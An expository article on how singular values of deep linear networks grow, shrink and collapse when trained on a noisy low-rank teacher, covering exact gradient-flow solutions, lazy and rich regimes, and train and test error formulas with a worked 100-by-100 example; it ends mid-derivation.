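# Shrinking and collapse of singular values in deep linear networks trained on a noisy low-rank teacher

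## The teacher, the student and the noisy training data

A deep linear network is a neural network in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable weights. An ordinary network also applies a nonlinear function after each multiplication. Without that step, the whole stack is equivalent to one matrix, the product of the layers. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, noted that depth therefore adds nothing to what a linear network can compute, and that such a network will perform badly on complex real-world problems. Theorists study linear networks to understand training. Because the layers multiply one another, the weights change in a nonlinear way, with long plateaus and sudden drops in error much like those of ordinary networks, but the mathematics is simple enough to solve.

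A solvable network can help explain overfitting. A network with more capacity than its task needs can learn the random errors in its training examples along with the real pattern, and it then does worse on new inputs. In a linear network, overfitting depends on the singular values of the network's matrix. Shrinkage means that a singular value settles below the matching one in the training data. Collapse means that training drives it to zero although the matching value in the data is positive. Both can remove noise or signal from what the network has learned.

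The 2013 exact solution describes how the singular values grow during training. Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An Analytic Theory of Generalization Dynamics and Transfer Learning*, extended it to errors on new inputs. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, added the randomness of the training steps.

### Singular values

The 2×2 matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) slides every point of the plane sideways by a distance equal to the point's height, so a grid of squares becomes a grid of parallelograms. Austin (2009), in *We Recommend a Singular Value Decomposition*, rotates the starting grid until its image has right angles again, at about 58.28 degrees. The matrix stretches a step of length 1 in that direction to 1.618 and shrinks a perpendicular one to 0.618. The two results are still perpendicular, so a circle of radius 1 becomes an ellipse whose half-axes have these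 lengths.

Every matrix, of any shape, has such a set of perpendicular directions. The stretch factors are its singular values, written s. The input directions are its right singular vectors v and the output directions its left singular vectors u, all of length 1. The matrix is then a sum,

M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where vᵀ is the vector v written as a row. Each term measures how much of the input lies along v, multiplies that amount by s, and sends the result out along u. A mode is one such term: a singular value together with its two vectors.

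The rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values above zero. A rank-one matrix has a single mode and maps every vector onto one line. The sum of the squared singular values equals the sum of the squared entries, and is a natural measure of a matrix's overall size. For the sliding matrix, the squared entries sum to 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 3, and the squared singular values sum to 2.618 + 0.382 = 3.

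Austin gives the example of a 15 by 25 picture of black and white pixels. Treated as a matrix, it has only three nonzero singular values: 14.72, 5.22 and 3.31. When a scanner adds small errors, these become 14.15, 4.67 and 3.00, and new ones appear, from 0.21 down to 0.05. The gap between 3.00 and 0.21 makes it obvious where to cut, and dropping the smaller values cleans up the picture. The linear-network problem also involves a low-rank matrix plus noise, but the noise is strong enough that the cut is no longer obvious.

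### A known rule and a network to fit it

To measure overfitting exactly, one has to know the right answer, so theorists generate the training data from a rule of their own. The teacher is that rule, a matrix W̄ that turns n input numbers into m output numbers and has a rank k far below both m and n. Lampinen and Ganguli pick its singular vectors at random and set its singular values by hand. The outputs in the training set are not exactly the teacher's. Each carries an error,

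y = W̄x + ε,

with ε drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.

The student is the network being trained. In the simplest case it has two weight matrices, W₁ from the input to a hidden layer of width d and W₂ from the hidden layer to the output, so it computes the linear map Ŵ = W₂W₁. The rank of Ŵ cannot exceed the width of the narrowest layer. Chen and colleagues therefore set d to the smaller of m and n, which lets the student represent any linear map of the right shape. Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, assume at least that width for every hidden layer of a deeper network. Lampinen and Ganguli also allow narrower students, provided the hidden layer is at least as wide as the teacher's rank. A student wider than the teacher's rank is overparameterised, meaning it can represent modes that the teacher does not have, and these extra modes can fit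 noise.

### How training uses the data

Training lowers the squared loss, which is half the sum, over all training examples, of the squared distance between the student's output and the recorded output. Gradient descent does this in small steps, each of which moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. For the two-layer student, one step is

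W₁ ← W₁ + η W₂ᵀ(Σyx − W₂W₁Σxx)

W₂ ← W₂ + η (Σyx − W₂W₁Σxx)W₁ᵀ

If X is the matrix whose columns are the training inputs and Y the matrix whose columns are the recorded outputs, then Σxx = XXᵀ and Σyx = YXᵀ. The training set affects the weights only through these two matrices.

Gradient flow is the limit of this procedure as the steps become infinitely small, with time t equal to the learning rate times the number of steps. Its differential equations are easier to solve than the discrete updates. Cohen and Razin point out that many results for gradient flow carry over to steps of ordinary size, either by a parallel proof or by a bound on the distance between the two paths.

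The equations are nonlinear even though the network is linear, because each layer's update contains the other layer's weights. At W₁ = W₂ = 0 both updates vanish, although a student that outputs zero for every input is not the best fit. A convex (bowl-shaped) loss is at its minimum wherever its slope is zero. Cohen and Razin use this argument to prove that the loss of a linear network is non-convex unless the zero map is the best fit.

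A further simplification comes from whitening, a common preprocessing step that transforms the inputs linearly until Σxx is the identity matrix. Every input direction then has the same strength, and no two are correlated. This takes at least n training examples, because fewer than n cannot cover all n input directions. With white inputs,

Σyx = (W̄X + E)Xᵀ = W̄XXᵀ + EXᵀ = W̄ + Z.

Here E holds the errors in the recorded outputs, and Z = EXᵀ is a matrix of independent Gaussian entries with the same variance as those in E. The training set is now summarized by one matrix, the teacher plus noise, called the data matrix. In the simplest case, there are exactly n examples and each input is 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. Each column of the data matrix is then the recorded output for one input.

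Saxe and colleagues restate an earlier result that the only stable fixed points of training in this setting are those where the student equals the best approximation to the data matrix that its hidden width allows. For a student of full width, that is the data matrix itself, including its noise.

There are therefore three matrices to keep track of, which Chen and colleagues distinguish by the mark above the letter. Lampinen and Ganguli put the hat on the data instead, so anyone comparing formulas across the two papers has to swap the marks.

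| Matrix | Symbol | Singular values | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | W̄ | s̄ | The true rule, of rank k |
| Data matrix | W̄ + Z | s̃ | The true rule plus the errors in the training outputs |
| Student | Ŵ = W₂W₁ | ŝ | The network's current map, which changes during training |

### Data noise and gradient noise

The word "noise" covers two different things in this literature, and they have opposite effects on singular values.

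Data noise is a matrix Z of errors that enter the recorded outputs once, before training starts, so every training step uses the same errors. The data matrix doesn't show which part came from the teacher and which from the errors. The noise inflates the teacher's strong singular values and adds many spurious ones, and a student trained for long enough learns both the inflated and the spurious values.

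Gradient noise is a new random error in each update. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the difference between the gradient computed from one random example and the average gradient over the whole data distribution. This difference is zero on average, and computing the gradient from a batch of b examples divides its variance by b. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train large networks, produces this noise because each step uses only a small random batch.

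Researchers also add gradient noise on purpose. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that picks a random example at each step and shifts its label by +σ or −σ. An example gets a new shift each time it is picked, whereas with data noise the errors in the labels stay the same throughout training.

Chen and colleagues include both kinds. With white inputs, their update for the first layer is

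W₁ ← W₁ + η W₂ᵀ(W̄ + Z − W₂W₁ − GₜXᵀ),

where Gₜ is the matrix of label errors drawn at step t. Z has no time index, so its effect accumulates. The errors in Gₜ average to zero, and one might expect them to cancel out. They do not quite cancel, because each one reaches the weights multiplied by W₂ᵀ. Large weights get large kicks and zero weights get none, and the net result is a pull towards zero that lowers the student's singular values and can eliminate the weak ones.

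Varre, Sagitova and Flammarion (2024), in *SGD vs GD*, found a similar contrast in the rank of a two-layer network's weights. In continuous time, plain gradient descent preserves the rank of the initial weights, while label noise reduces it regardless of initialization.

The effect of gradient noise also depends on its source. With exactly n white examples, a student that has copied the data matrix fits every example perfectly, so the gradient is zero on every batch and batch sampling adds no noise. Label noise persists because each step adds new errors to the labels, which no fixed student can fit.

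### The running example

In this example, the teacher has 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a single mode with singular value 2, so W̄ = 2uvᵀ. The training set has 100 white examples. Each entry of the noise matrix Z is Gaussian with variance 1/100, so a typical entry is about 0.1 in size. A rank-one matrix of this shape has 199 free parameters. The student's map has 10,000 entries, and its two layers have 20,000 weights in total.

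The noise variance of 1/100 follows Lampinen and Ganguli, who divide the variance by the number of inputs. If the entries had variance 1, the largest singular value of a 100×100 noise matrix would be about 20 and would grow with the size of the matrix, so it could not be compared with a fixed teacher. Dividing by the number of inputs keeps this value near 2 for square matrices of any size, and each teacher singular value is then a signal-to-noise ratio. Because only this ratio matters, a teacher singular value of 1 with noise of strength 0.5 would pose the same problem as a value of 2 does here, where the noise has strength 1.

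The test error measures how well the student does on new inputs. It compares the student's output with the teacher's noise-free output, and divides the average squared difference by the average squared size of the teacher's output. When the new inputs have uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, the error depends only on the matrices:

test error = ‖Ŵ − W̄‖² / ‖W̄‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. A perfect student scores 0, and a student that outputs zero for every input scores exactly 1.

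If training runs until the student equals the data matrix, its training error is zero. The difference Ŵ − W̄ is then the noise matrix Z, whose 10,000 entries have an average square of 1/100, giving a total squared size of about 100. The teacher's squared size is 2² = 4, so the test error is about 100/4 = 25, and in a matrix this large chance moves it by only about a third of a point either way. A student that fits its training data perfectly therefore has about 25 times as much error on new inputs as one that always outputs zero. The error grows with the size of the problem, reaching about 250 for the same teacher with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs.

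The teacher is easier to tell apart from the noise by looking at modes than at single entries. A typical entry of the teacher is 0.02, while a typical entry of the noise is 0.1. But all of the teacher's squared size of 4 is in one mode, while the noise's squared size of 100 is spread over a hundred modes, an average of 1 each. Most of the error of 25 therefore comes from many modes that are individually weaker than the teacher's, and a student that kept only the strongest mode of the data matrix would avoid nearly all of it.

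## How gradient descent learns one singular value at a time (from 2013)

A full-width student ends up equal to the data matrix, but the path matters because training can stop early. Saxe and colleagues solved this path exactly for a student with a special initialization. Each of the student's singular values follows its own S-shaped curve, which rises sooner when the matching singular value of the data is larger.

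### One equation per mode

Let W̃ stand for the data matrix W̄ + Z. Under gradient flow with white inputs, the two weight matrices follow

dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(W̃ − W₂W₁)

dW₂/dt = (W̃ − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

In the running example these are 20,000 equations, one per weight, and they all interact. A change of coordinates removes most of the interaction. For each mode i of the data matrix, with singular vectors ũᵢ and ṽᵢ, take

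aᵢ = W₁ṽᵢ and bᵢ = W₂ᵀũᵢ.

Both are vectors with one entry per hidden unit. The vector aᵢ is the activity that the input ṽᵢ causes in the hidden layer, and bᵢ holds the weights from the hidden layer to the output direction ũᵢ. Their dot product aᵢ·bᵢ is the strength at which the student reproduces mode i, so it has to rise to s̃ᵢ. A product aᵢ·bⱼ of two different modes is crosstalk, where an input belonging to one mode causes output belonging to another, and it has to vanish. In these coordinates the first equation reads

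daᵢ/dt = (s̃ᵢ − aᵢ·bᵢ)bᵢ − Σ (aᵢ·bⱼ)bⱼ, summed over all j ≠ i,

and the equation for bᵢ is the same with a and b exchanged. The first term pulls aᵢ and bᵢ towards each other until their product reaches s̃ᵢ. The sum pushes aᵢ away from the b-vectors of all other modes.

This competition between modes makes the equations hard to solve in general, so Saxe and colleagues chose initial weights that avoid it. They set aᵢ and bᵢ along the same unit vector rᵢ, with r₁, r₂, … all perpendicular to one another. Every crosstalk product is then zero, and stays zero because each update of aᵢ or bᵢ also points along rᵢ. In this aligned start, the student's singular vectors already equal those of the data matrix. Setting it up requires computing the singular vectors of the training data first, so it is useful for analysis but impractical for training.

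Each mode now has only two numbers, the length a of its first vector and the length b of its second:

da/dt = b(s̃ − ab)

db/dt = a(s̃ − ab)

Multiplying the first line by 2a and the second by 2b gives the same right-hand side twice. So a² and b² grow at the same rate, and a² − b² never changes. If the weights start balanced, with a = b, they stay balanced. The student's singular value is ŝ = ab, and the product rule gives dŝ/dt = (a² + b²)(s̃ − ŝ). With a = b this becomes

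dŝ/dt = 2ŝ(s̃ − ŝ).

### The S-shaped curve

The ratio ŝ/(s̃ − ŝ) compares what the student has learned of a mode with what it still lacks. According to the equation above, this ratio grows exponentially at the rate 2s̃. Starting from ŝ = ε and solving for ŝ gives

ŝ(t) = s̃e^(2s̃t) / (e^(2s̃t) − 1 + s̃/ε).

This is the logistic curve, which also describes a population growing in a limited space. Growth is slow at first because the factor ŝ is small, and slow at the end because the factor s̃ − ŝ is small. The student reaches half of s̃ when the ratio equals 1, at time

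t = ln(s̃/ε − 1) / (2s̃).

In the running example, noise raises the teacher's singular value of 2 to about 2.5, the largest in the data matrix. The strongest modes that come from noise alone lie near 2. Starting from ε = 0.001, the mode at 2.5 reaches its halfway point at t ≈ 1.6, a noise mode at 2 at t ≈ 1.9, and a noise mode at 0.5 at t ≈ 6.2. With a learning rate of 0.01, these times correspond to about 160, 190 and 620 steps.

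Zero is a fixed point of the equation, since dŝ/dt = 0 when ŝ = 0. In the original weights it is a saddle, because the loss falls if a and b grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. If ŝ starts just above zero, it grows exponentially, since dŝ/dt ≈ 2s̃ŝ there. It doubles every 0.14 time units for s̃ = 2.5 and every 0.69 for s̃ = 0.5. Growing from 0.001 to half of 2.5 takes about ten doublings, and during most of them the change is too small to affect the loss much. This is why the training error of such networks has long plateaus followed by sudden drops.

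Lampinen and Ganguli describe the same result as a wave that sweeps from large singular values to small ones. At any moment the student has learned the modes above some threshold and little of those below it. (Their text gives the threshold as t/τ, where τ is a time constant. That would rise during training, but the half-way formula shows that the threshold falls.) The transition is gradual. A mode takes a time of ln(81)/(2s̃) to go from 10% to 90% of its final value, which is 0.88 for the mode at 2.5 and 1.1 for the mode at 2. The half-way points of these two modes are only about 0.3 apart, so their learning curves overlap heavily. When the student has learned 90% of the strongest mode, it has already learned 60% of the strongest noise mode.

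A smaller initial value ε separates the curves, because the waiting time grows with ln(1/ε) while the climb takes as long as before. The effect is weak, since ε has to be about two billionths for the mode with singular value 2.5 to reach 90% before the mode with singular value 2 reaches 10%.

### Balance holds for whole matrices

The conservation of a² − b² does not depend on the aligned start. Cohen and Razin give a short proof for any linear network under gradient flow and any smooth loss. For two layers and the squared loss, the update equations give

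W₂ᵀ(dW₂/dt) = W₂ᵀ(W̃ − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ = (dW₁/dt)W₁ᵀ.

Adding each side's transpose to it gives d(W₂ᵀW₂)/dt = d(W₁W₁ᵀ)/dt, so W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ is constant. If it is zero, the two layers have the same nonzero singular values, and the left singular vectors of W₁ are the right singular vectors of W₂.

A student with small weights is close to balanced even without being set up that way, and the imbalance stays the same size as the weights grow. Suppose one mode starts with a = 0.1 and b = 0, which gives an imbalance of a² − b² = 0.01. When ab reaches 2.5, a is 1.583 and b is 1.580.

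### What more layers change

With L weight matrices, an aligned start gives each mode L factors, one per layer, and ŝ is their product. The gradient for one factor contains the product of all the others. If the factors are equal, each is ŝ^(1/L), and adding up the L contributions gives

dŝ/dt = L ŝ^(2−2/L) (s̃ − ŝ).

(Saxe and colleagues count layers of neurons, so their layer count is one higher for the same network.) For L = 2 this is the equation solved above. For L = 1 the exponent 2 − 2/L is zero and the equation reduces to dŝ/dt = s̃ − ŝ. A one-layer student thus learns every mode at the same rate, signal and noise alike, rather than one after another. Deeper students learn modes in sequence because of the factor ŝ^(2−2/L), which Cohen and Razin compare to momentum because training is fastest along directions in which the student has already moved.

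Near zero, the growth of a two-layer student is exponential. For deeper students it is slower than that, and the wait grows as a power of 1/ε instead of its logarithm. The equation can be integrated for the running example, again from ε = 0.001:

| Weight matrices | Half-way time, s̃ = 2.5 | s̃ = 2 | s̃ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 17.8 |
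| 4 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 30.8 |

Adding depth separates the modes much better than reducing ε does. When the strongest mode overall reaches 90%, the strongest noise mode is still below 10% with three matrices, compared with 60% with two.

At a fixed learning rate, the time to learn the mode at 2.5 is longest at about eleven matrices, then falls towards zero as depth goes to infinity. Saxe and colleagues point out that this limit is an artefact of continuous time. The largest stable learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/L, and once they account for that, an infinitely deep network is slower than a two-matrix one by a finite amount, of order s̃/ε. They tested this on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, using networks of 3 to 100 layers of neurons, a starting strength of 0.001 and the best of twenty learning rates for each depth. The number of steps levelled off as depth grew,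 as the theory predicts.

Saxe and colleagues recommended large starting strengths because they wanted fast training. A student needs small starting strengths to learn the teacher before the noise, but then it trains more slowly.

### From random weights

Real training starts from random weights, whose singular vectors are unrelated to the data. Saxe and colleagues simulated this case with 32 orthogonal inputs, 1,000 outputs and small random initial weights, and the mode strengths stayed close to the formula's predictions. The same was true for a network with a nonlinear (tanh) hidden layer, though the researchers warned that this probably depends on the task.

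The equations for aᵢ and bᵢ explain why the formula still works. While all weights are small, the crosstalk terms are negligible, leaving daᵢ/dt ≈ s̃ᵢbᵢ and dbᵢ/dt ≈ s̃ᵢaᵢ. The sum aᵢ + bᵢ then grows like e^(s̃ᵢt), while the difference aᵢ − bᵢ shrinks like e^(−s̃ᵢt). *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (2026) shows that this holds for any starting directions. So aᵢ and bᵢ soon become nearly equal in direction and length, as the aligned start assumed. The formula also requires the vectors of different modes to be perpendicular. With 100 hidden units, random directions nearly are, with a typical cosine of 0.1, and competition between modes removes most of the remaining overlap.

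*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves a sharp version of this for large matrices and a vanishing starting scale ρ. The student's singular vectors turn towards those of the data within a time that does not depend on ρ, while the loss stays practically flat. The singular values leave zero later, strongest first, each at about ln(1/ρ)/(2s̃), which is the leading term of the half-way formula. The running example starts at 0.001, where ln(1/ρ) is only 6.9, so its two phases are less distinct than in the theorem.

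All of this assumes small weights. With larger ones, the mode equation changes. If a and b are unequal, then (a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4ŝ², and since a² − b² is constant, the speed becomes

dŝ/dt = 2√(ŝ² + g²) (s̃ − ŝ), with g = |a² − b²|/2.

When ŝ is far above g, this reduces to the S-curve equation. When ŝ is far below g, the speed is 2g(s̃ − ŝ), so the gap between ŝ and s̃ shrinks by the same fraction per unit of time in every mode, as in a one-layer network. Researchers call learning in this second case lazy, because the weights change little relative to their size.

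Tu, Aranguri and Jacot (2024), in *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks*, found the same formula for ordinary random weights. For a student much wider than its inputs and outputs, σ²w replaces g, where σ is the standard deviation of the weights and w is the hidden width. The reason is slightly different. Here aᵢ and bᵢ are long and start with equal lengths, but their product is small because they are nearly perpendicular. Tu and colleagues call a singular value lazy while it is below σ²w and active once it is above. All of them start lazy. During this short phase the student moves straight towards the data matrix, which aligns its singular vectors with the data's. The strongest modes then cross the threshold, speed up and converge while the others barely move.

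The threshold of Tu and colleagues determines whether the student learns modes one after another. If the running example has a hidden layer of 1,000 units, weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 put the threshold at 0.1, and the mode at 2.5 soon becomes active. A standard deviation of 0.1 puts the threshold at 10, above every singular value in the data, so all modes stay lazy and the student fits signal and noise at the same rate. Tu and colleagues also prove that a student in the active regime recovers a low-rank teacher, but they assume that the teacher's singular values grow in proportion to the matrix size d while the noise grows only like √d. The theorem does not guarantee recovery in the running example, where the signal mode is at 2.5 and the noise reaches 2.

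The lazy phase also keeps modes from getting stuck at zero. In a perfectly balanced student, a mode whose a and b start with opposite signs rises to ŝ = 0 and stops there. If the signs are random, each mode has an even chance of getting stuck. With g above zero, the speed at ŝ = 0 is 2gs̃, so ŝ passes through zero.

### Exact solutions for other starts

Varre, Vladarean and colleagues (2023), in *On the spectral bias of two-layer linear networks*, studied a deliberately unbalanced initialization. The second layer is zero, and the first is an orthogonal matrix scaled by √(2γ). The student's map therefore starts at exactly zero, but training can begin because the first layer is nonzero. With white inputs, the singular vectors of the student's map stay fixed throughout training, and the speed formula above holds with g = γ.

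They proved that the final map does not depend on γ. With white inputs, it always equals the data matrix. But γ does change the hidden layer. For a data singular value s̃, the first layer ends with the singular value (√(s̃² + γ²) + γ)^(1/2), and in input directions that no output uses, it keeps its starting value √(2γ). With γ = 0.001, the modes at 2.5 and 0.5 end with first-layer values of 1.58 and 0.71, while an unused direction stays at 0.04. With γ = 10, the three values are 4.51, 4.47 and 4.47, so the hidden layer reflects almost nothing about the task. A small γ gives the hidden layer a low rank only when there are fewer outputs than inputs or the data matrix itself has low rank. In the running example, the noise fills all 100 modes, and they all end up in the hidden layer.

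Exact solutions that don't require aligned initial weights predate the 2013 result. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) traces them to Fukumizu, who solved the two-layer equations in 1998 for balanced weights with any singular vectors. Random Gaussian weights do not meet the balance condition. In *From Lazy to Rich* (2024), Dominé, Anguita and colleagues relaxed it to W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI, which allows one layer to be stronger than the other by the same amount in every hidden direction. They stack both weight matrices into one matrix Q and track QQᵀ, which contains the student's map and the correlations within each layer. QQᵀ obeys a matrix Riccati equation, a quadratic differential equation with a known solution.

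For an aligned start, their solution reduces to the speed formula with g = |λ|/2. The curves become S-shaped as λ goes to zero and exponential as |λ| becomes very large. The theorem requires white inputs and a hidden width equal to the smaller of the input and output dimensions, so it covers the running example with 100 hidden units but not a student with extra hidden units.

### Which directions in the weights move

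A student can be aligned with the data, as in the aligned start, or its layers can be aligned with each other, meaning that the left singular vectors of each weight matrix are the right singular vectors of the next, regardless of the data. Results about one kind of alignment do not carry over to the other.

*The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (Yaras, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the individual layers change during training. Every layer starts as an orthogonal matrix scaled by a small ε, the inputs are white, and the data matrix has rank r. In each square layer, training changes only a subspace of dimension 2r. The singular vectors outside it never move, and their shared singular value stays close to ε. Neighbouring layers have matching subspaces, and the singular vectors inside them may rotate. For a noise-free rank-one teacher with 100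 inputs and outputs, this would confine learning to 2 of the 100 dimensions in every layer. But the theorem requires 2r to be smaller than the number of inputs. Noise in the outputs gives the data matrix full rank, so the theorem no longer guarantees that any direction stays unchanged.

Layers can also become aligned during training. In an experiment in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025), the target was a 100×100 matrix of rank 5. The last layer started at zero, and the others started as unrelated orthogonal matrices scaled by 0.01. After some steps of gradient descent, the singular vectors of neighbouring layers lined up.

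Radhakrishnan, Nichani and colleagues (2020), in *On Alignment in Deep Linear Neural Networks*, looked for initializations from which the layers stay aligned at every step, their shared singular vectors never change, and the training error goes to zero. For fully connected networks with at least three square layers, they proved that such an initialization exists exactly when two orthogonal matrices U and V make both UᵀYXᵀV and VᵀXXᵀV diagonal. White inputs always meet this condition. Their XXᵀ is the identity, so the second matrix is diagonal for any V, and the singular vectors of YXᵀ make the first one diagonal. With correlated inputs the condition usually fails. In one experiment with random 9×9 inputs and targets, a network that started aligned did not stay aligned.

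The paper's best-known negative result, that alignment is impossible on sufficiently large datasets, covers networks whose layers have a restricted form, not the fully connected student. Convolutional layers, which apply one small filter across a whole image, are an example. If the allowed k×k weight matrices form a space of dimension below k − 1, and there are at least k generic training examples, then no layer-aligned network fits the data exactly, apart from the trivial case where every layer is a multiple of the identity. For a linear convolutional autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input) with 3×3 filters, this space has dimension 9, so the theorem applies to images of 4×4 pixels or more, given at least as many images as pixels.

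The result is also consistent with the conservation of balance. A balanced, fully connected network under gradient flow keeps its layers aligned on any data, but the shared singular vectors can rotate together. Radhakrishnan and colleagues require those vectors to stay fixed.

Large nonlinear networks start far from all these conditions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) measured the singular vectors of neighbouring layers in several architectures and found no alignment at the start of training. A weak signal of alignment appeared in the strongest modes and then faded. In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, a pattern appeared between the query and key matrices, which have no nonlinearity between them.

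## Training and test error as sums of alignment terms (2018)

The S-shaped curves give the student's singular values throughout training. Training error depends on the student's distance from the data matrix, and test error on its distance from the teacher. Lampinen and Ganguli wrote both distances as sums over singular values and singular vectors, and Chen and colleagues restated these sums using the notation s̄, s̃ and ŝ.

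### The distance between two matrices

For two numbers, (a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab. Applying this to every pair of matching entries in two matrices A and B and adding up the results gives

‖A − B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2⟨A, B⟩,

where ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The terms ‖A‖² and ‖B‖² are sums of squared singular values. To find ⟨A, B⟩, take one mode from each matrix, with vectors u, v and u′, v′. The entry of uvᵀ in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ, so the sum of products splits into two factors:

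⟨uvᵀ, u′v′ᵀ⟩ = (u·u′)(v·v′).

All these vectors have length 1, so each factor is the cosine of an angle. The product is 1 if the two modes have the same input and output directions. It is 0 if either pair of directions is perpendicular, even if the student mode's other direction exactly matches the teacher's. It is −1 if the input directions are the same and the output directions are opposite.

### Training error

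The training error is the squared difference between the student's outputs and the recorded outputs, divided by the squared size of the recorded outputs:

training error = ‖ŴX − Y‖² / ‖Y‖².

Whitening turns this into a distance between the student and the data matrix W̃. With exactly n white examples, X is a square matrix with XXᵀ = I, which means that it only rotates or reflects. Multiplying by Xᵀ therefore leaves the size of a matrix unchanged, and it turns ŴX − Y into Ŵ − YXᵀ = Ŵ − W̃. Expanding the squared distance gives

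training error = [ Σⱼ ŝⱼ² + Σᵢ s̃ᵢ² − 2 Σᵢ Σⱼ s̃ᵢ ŝⱼ (ũᵢ·ûⱼ)(ṽᵢ·v̂ⱼ) ] / Σᵢ s̃ᵢ².

The sum of ŝⱼ² increases the error as the student's singular values grow, whatever the directions of its modes. The sum of s̃ᵢ² is the squared Frobenius norm of the data matrix and stays fixed during training. The double sum has one term for each pair of student and data modes, and it lowers the error where their directions agree, in proportion to both singular values.

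With more than n white examples, no linear map of the inputs can fit all of the label noise. The part that cannot be fitted adds the constant ‖Y‖² − ‖W̃‖² to the formula's numerator, and the denominator becomes ‖Y‖². Chen and colleagues allow n or more examples but leave out this constant. In their simulations, which used 1,024 examples with 64 inputs, the student cannot fit about 15/16 of the label noise. The omission does not affect training, because the constant does not depend on the weights.

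### Test error

On a new input x, the student misses the teacher's output by (Ŵ − W̄)x. Writing M for Ŵ − W̄, output number i is off by Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ. Squaring this produces terms with xⱼ² and terms with products of two different coordinates. If the inputs are isotropic, meaning that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have the same variance σ², the products average to zero and each xⱼ² averages to σ². The average squared miss is then σ²‖Ŵ − W̄‖². The average squared size of the teacher's output is σ²‖W̄‖² by the same argument, so σ² cancels:

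test error = [ Σⱼ ŝⱼ² + Σᵢ s̄ᵢ² − 2 Σᵢ Σⱼ s̄ᵢ ŝⱼ (ūᵢ·ûⱼ)(v̄ᵢ·v̂ⱼ) ] / Σᵢ s̄ᵢ².

Lampinen and Ganguli draw their test inputs from a Gaussian distribution, but the argument uses only the inputs' variances and correlations. If the inputs varied more along some directions than others, errors along those directions would count for more and the formula would no longer hold.

The training and test errors have the same structure and share the term Σŝⱼ², but the training error compares the student with the recorded outputs, in which signal and noise are already mixed, while the test error compares it with the teacher. The teacher's singular values and vectors therefore do not appear in the training error, and the data matrix does not appear in the test error. Label noise can raise the test error only by changing the student, so a student that learned the same map from clean labels would have the same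 test error.

A student that starts with random singular vectors and tiny singular values barely aligns with either target and has a norm near zero, so both errors start very close to 1. In the running example, a hundred student modes of strength 0.001 add only 0.000025 to the test error.

### A student aligned with the data

From an aligned start, the student's singular vectors equal those of the data matrix throughout training. In the training error, the product of cosines is then 1 when a student mode meets its own data mode and 0 otherwise, so the double sum shrinks to a single one:

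training error = Σᵢ (s̃ᵢ − ŝᵢ)² / Σᵢ s̃ᵢ².

Every mode of the data matrix contributes to the training error in the same way, whether it came from the teacher or from the noise. A student with fewer hidden units than the data matrix has modes cannot reach zero training error, because each missing mode adds its full s̃ᵢ² to the sum.

The test error depends on how well the data's singular vectors match the teacher's. In large matrices, a sufficiently strong teacher mode has one data mode that partly agrees with it. Their overlap O is the product of the two cosines. The agreement between any other pair of data and teacher modes tends to zero as the matrices grow, provided that the teacher's singular values are all different. This leaves

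test error = [ Σ (ŝᵢ² − 2ŝᵢs̄ᵢOᵢ + s̄ᵢ²) + Σ ŝⱼ² ] / Σ s̄ᵢ²,

where i runs over the teacher modes and j over the noise modes. A noise mode adds the square of whatever strength the student gives it, with nothing to offset the cost.

For the running example, a theorem about large matrices proved in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) gives O = 0.75. A student that has fully learned the strongest mode has ŝ = 2.5, against a teacher value of 2. That mode contributes 6.25 − 7.5 + 4 = 2.75, so if the noise modes are still near zero, the test error is 2.75/4 ≈ 0.69. A single noise mode of strength 2 would add 4/4 = 1, making the student do worse than one that outputs zero for every input.

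Lampinen and Ganguli write a teacher mode's contribution in another form,

(ŝ − s̄)² + 2ŝs̄(1 − O),

which separates an error of strength from an error of direction. At ŝ = 2.5 the strength error is 0.25 and the direction error is 2.5. Most of the damage thus comes from the singular vectors, and only a little from the inflated singular value.

The formula is a limit for large matrices, but it is already close at size 100 for the fully trained student. In the limit, the noise modes have an average squared singular value of 1, so 99 of them add 99 to the squared distance from the teacher. The teacher's mode adds 2.75, and dividing the total by the teacher's squared size of 4 gives a test error of 25.4. Calculating the error directly from the noise matrix gives 25. The two differ partly because the data matrix has a total squared size of about 104, of which the strongest mode accounts for 6.25,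 leaving 97.75 for the noise modes instead of 99. Together, the noise modes also align slightly with the teacher, which lowers the squared distance by another 0.5.

Lampinen and Ganguli tested both formulas on students with 100 inputs, 50 hidden units and 50 outputs, using teachers of rank one and rank three. The predicted errors closely matched those of simulated students whose weights started aligned with the data's singular vectors. Students with random initial weights followed nearly the same curves slightly later, since their weights first had to align. The delay was longer in students with three hidden layers.

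### The best strength for a mode

A teacher mode's contribution to the test error is quadratic in ŝ, and completing the square gives

ŝ² − 2ŝs̄O + s̄² = (ŝ − s̄O)² + s̄²(1 − O²).

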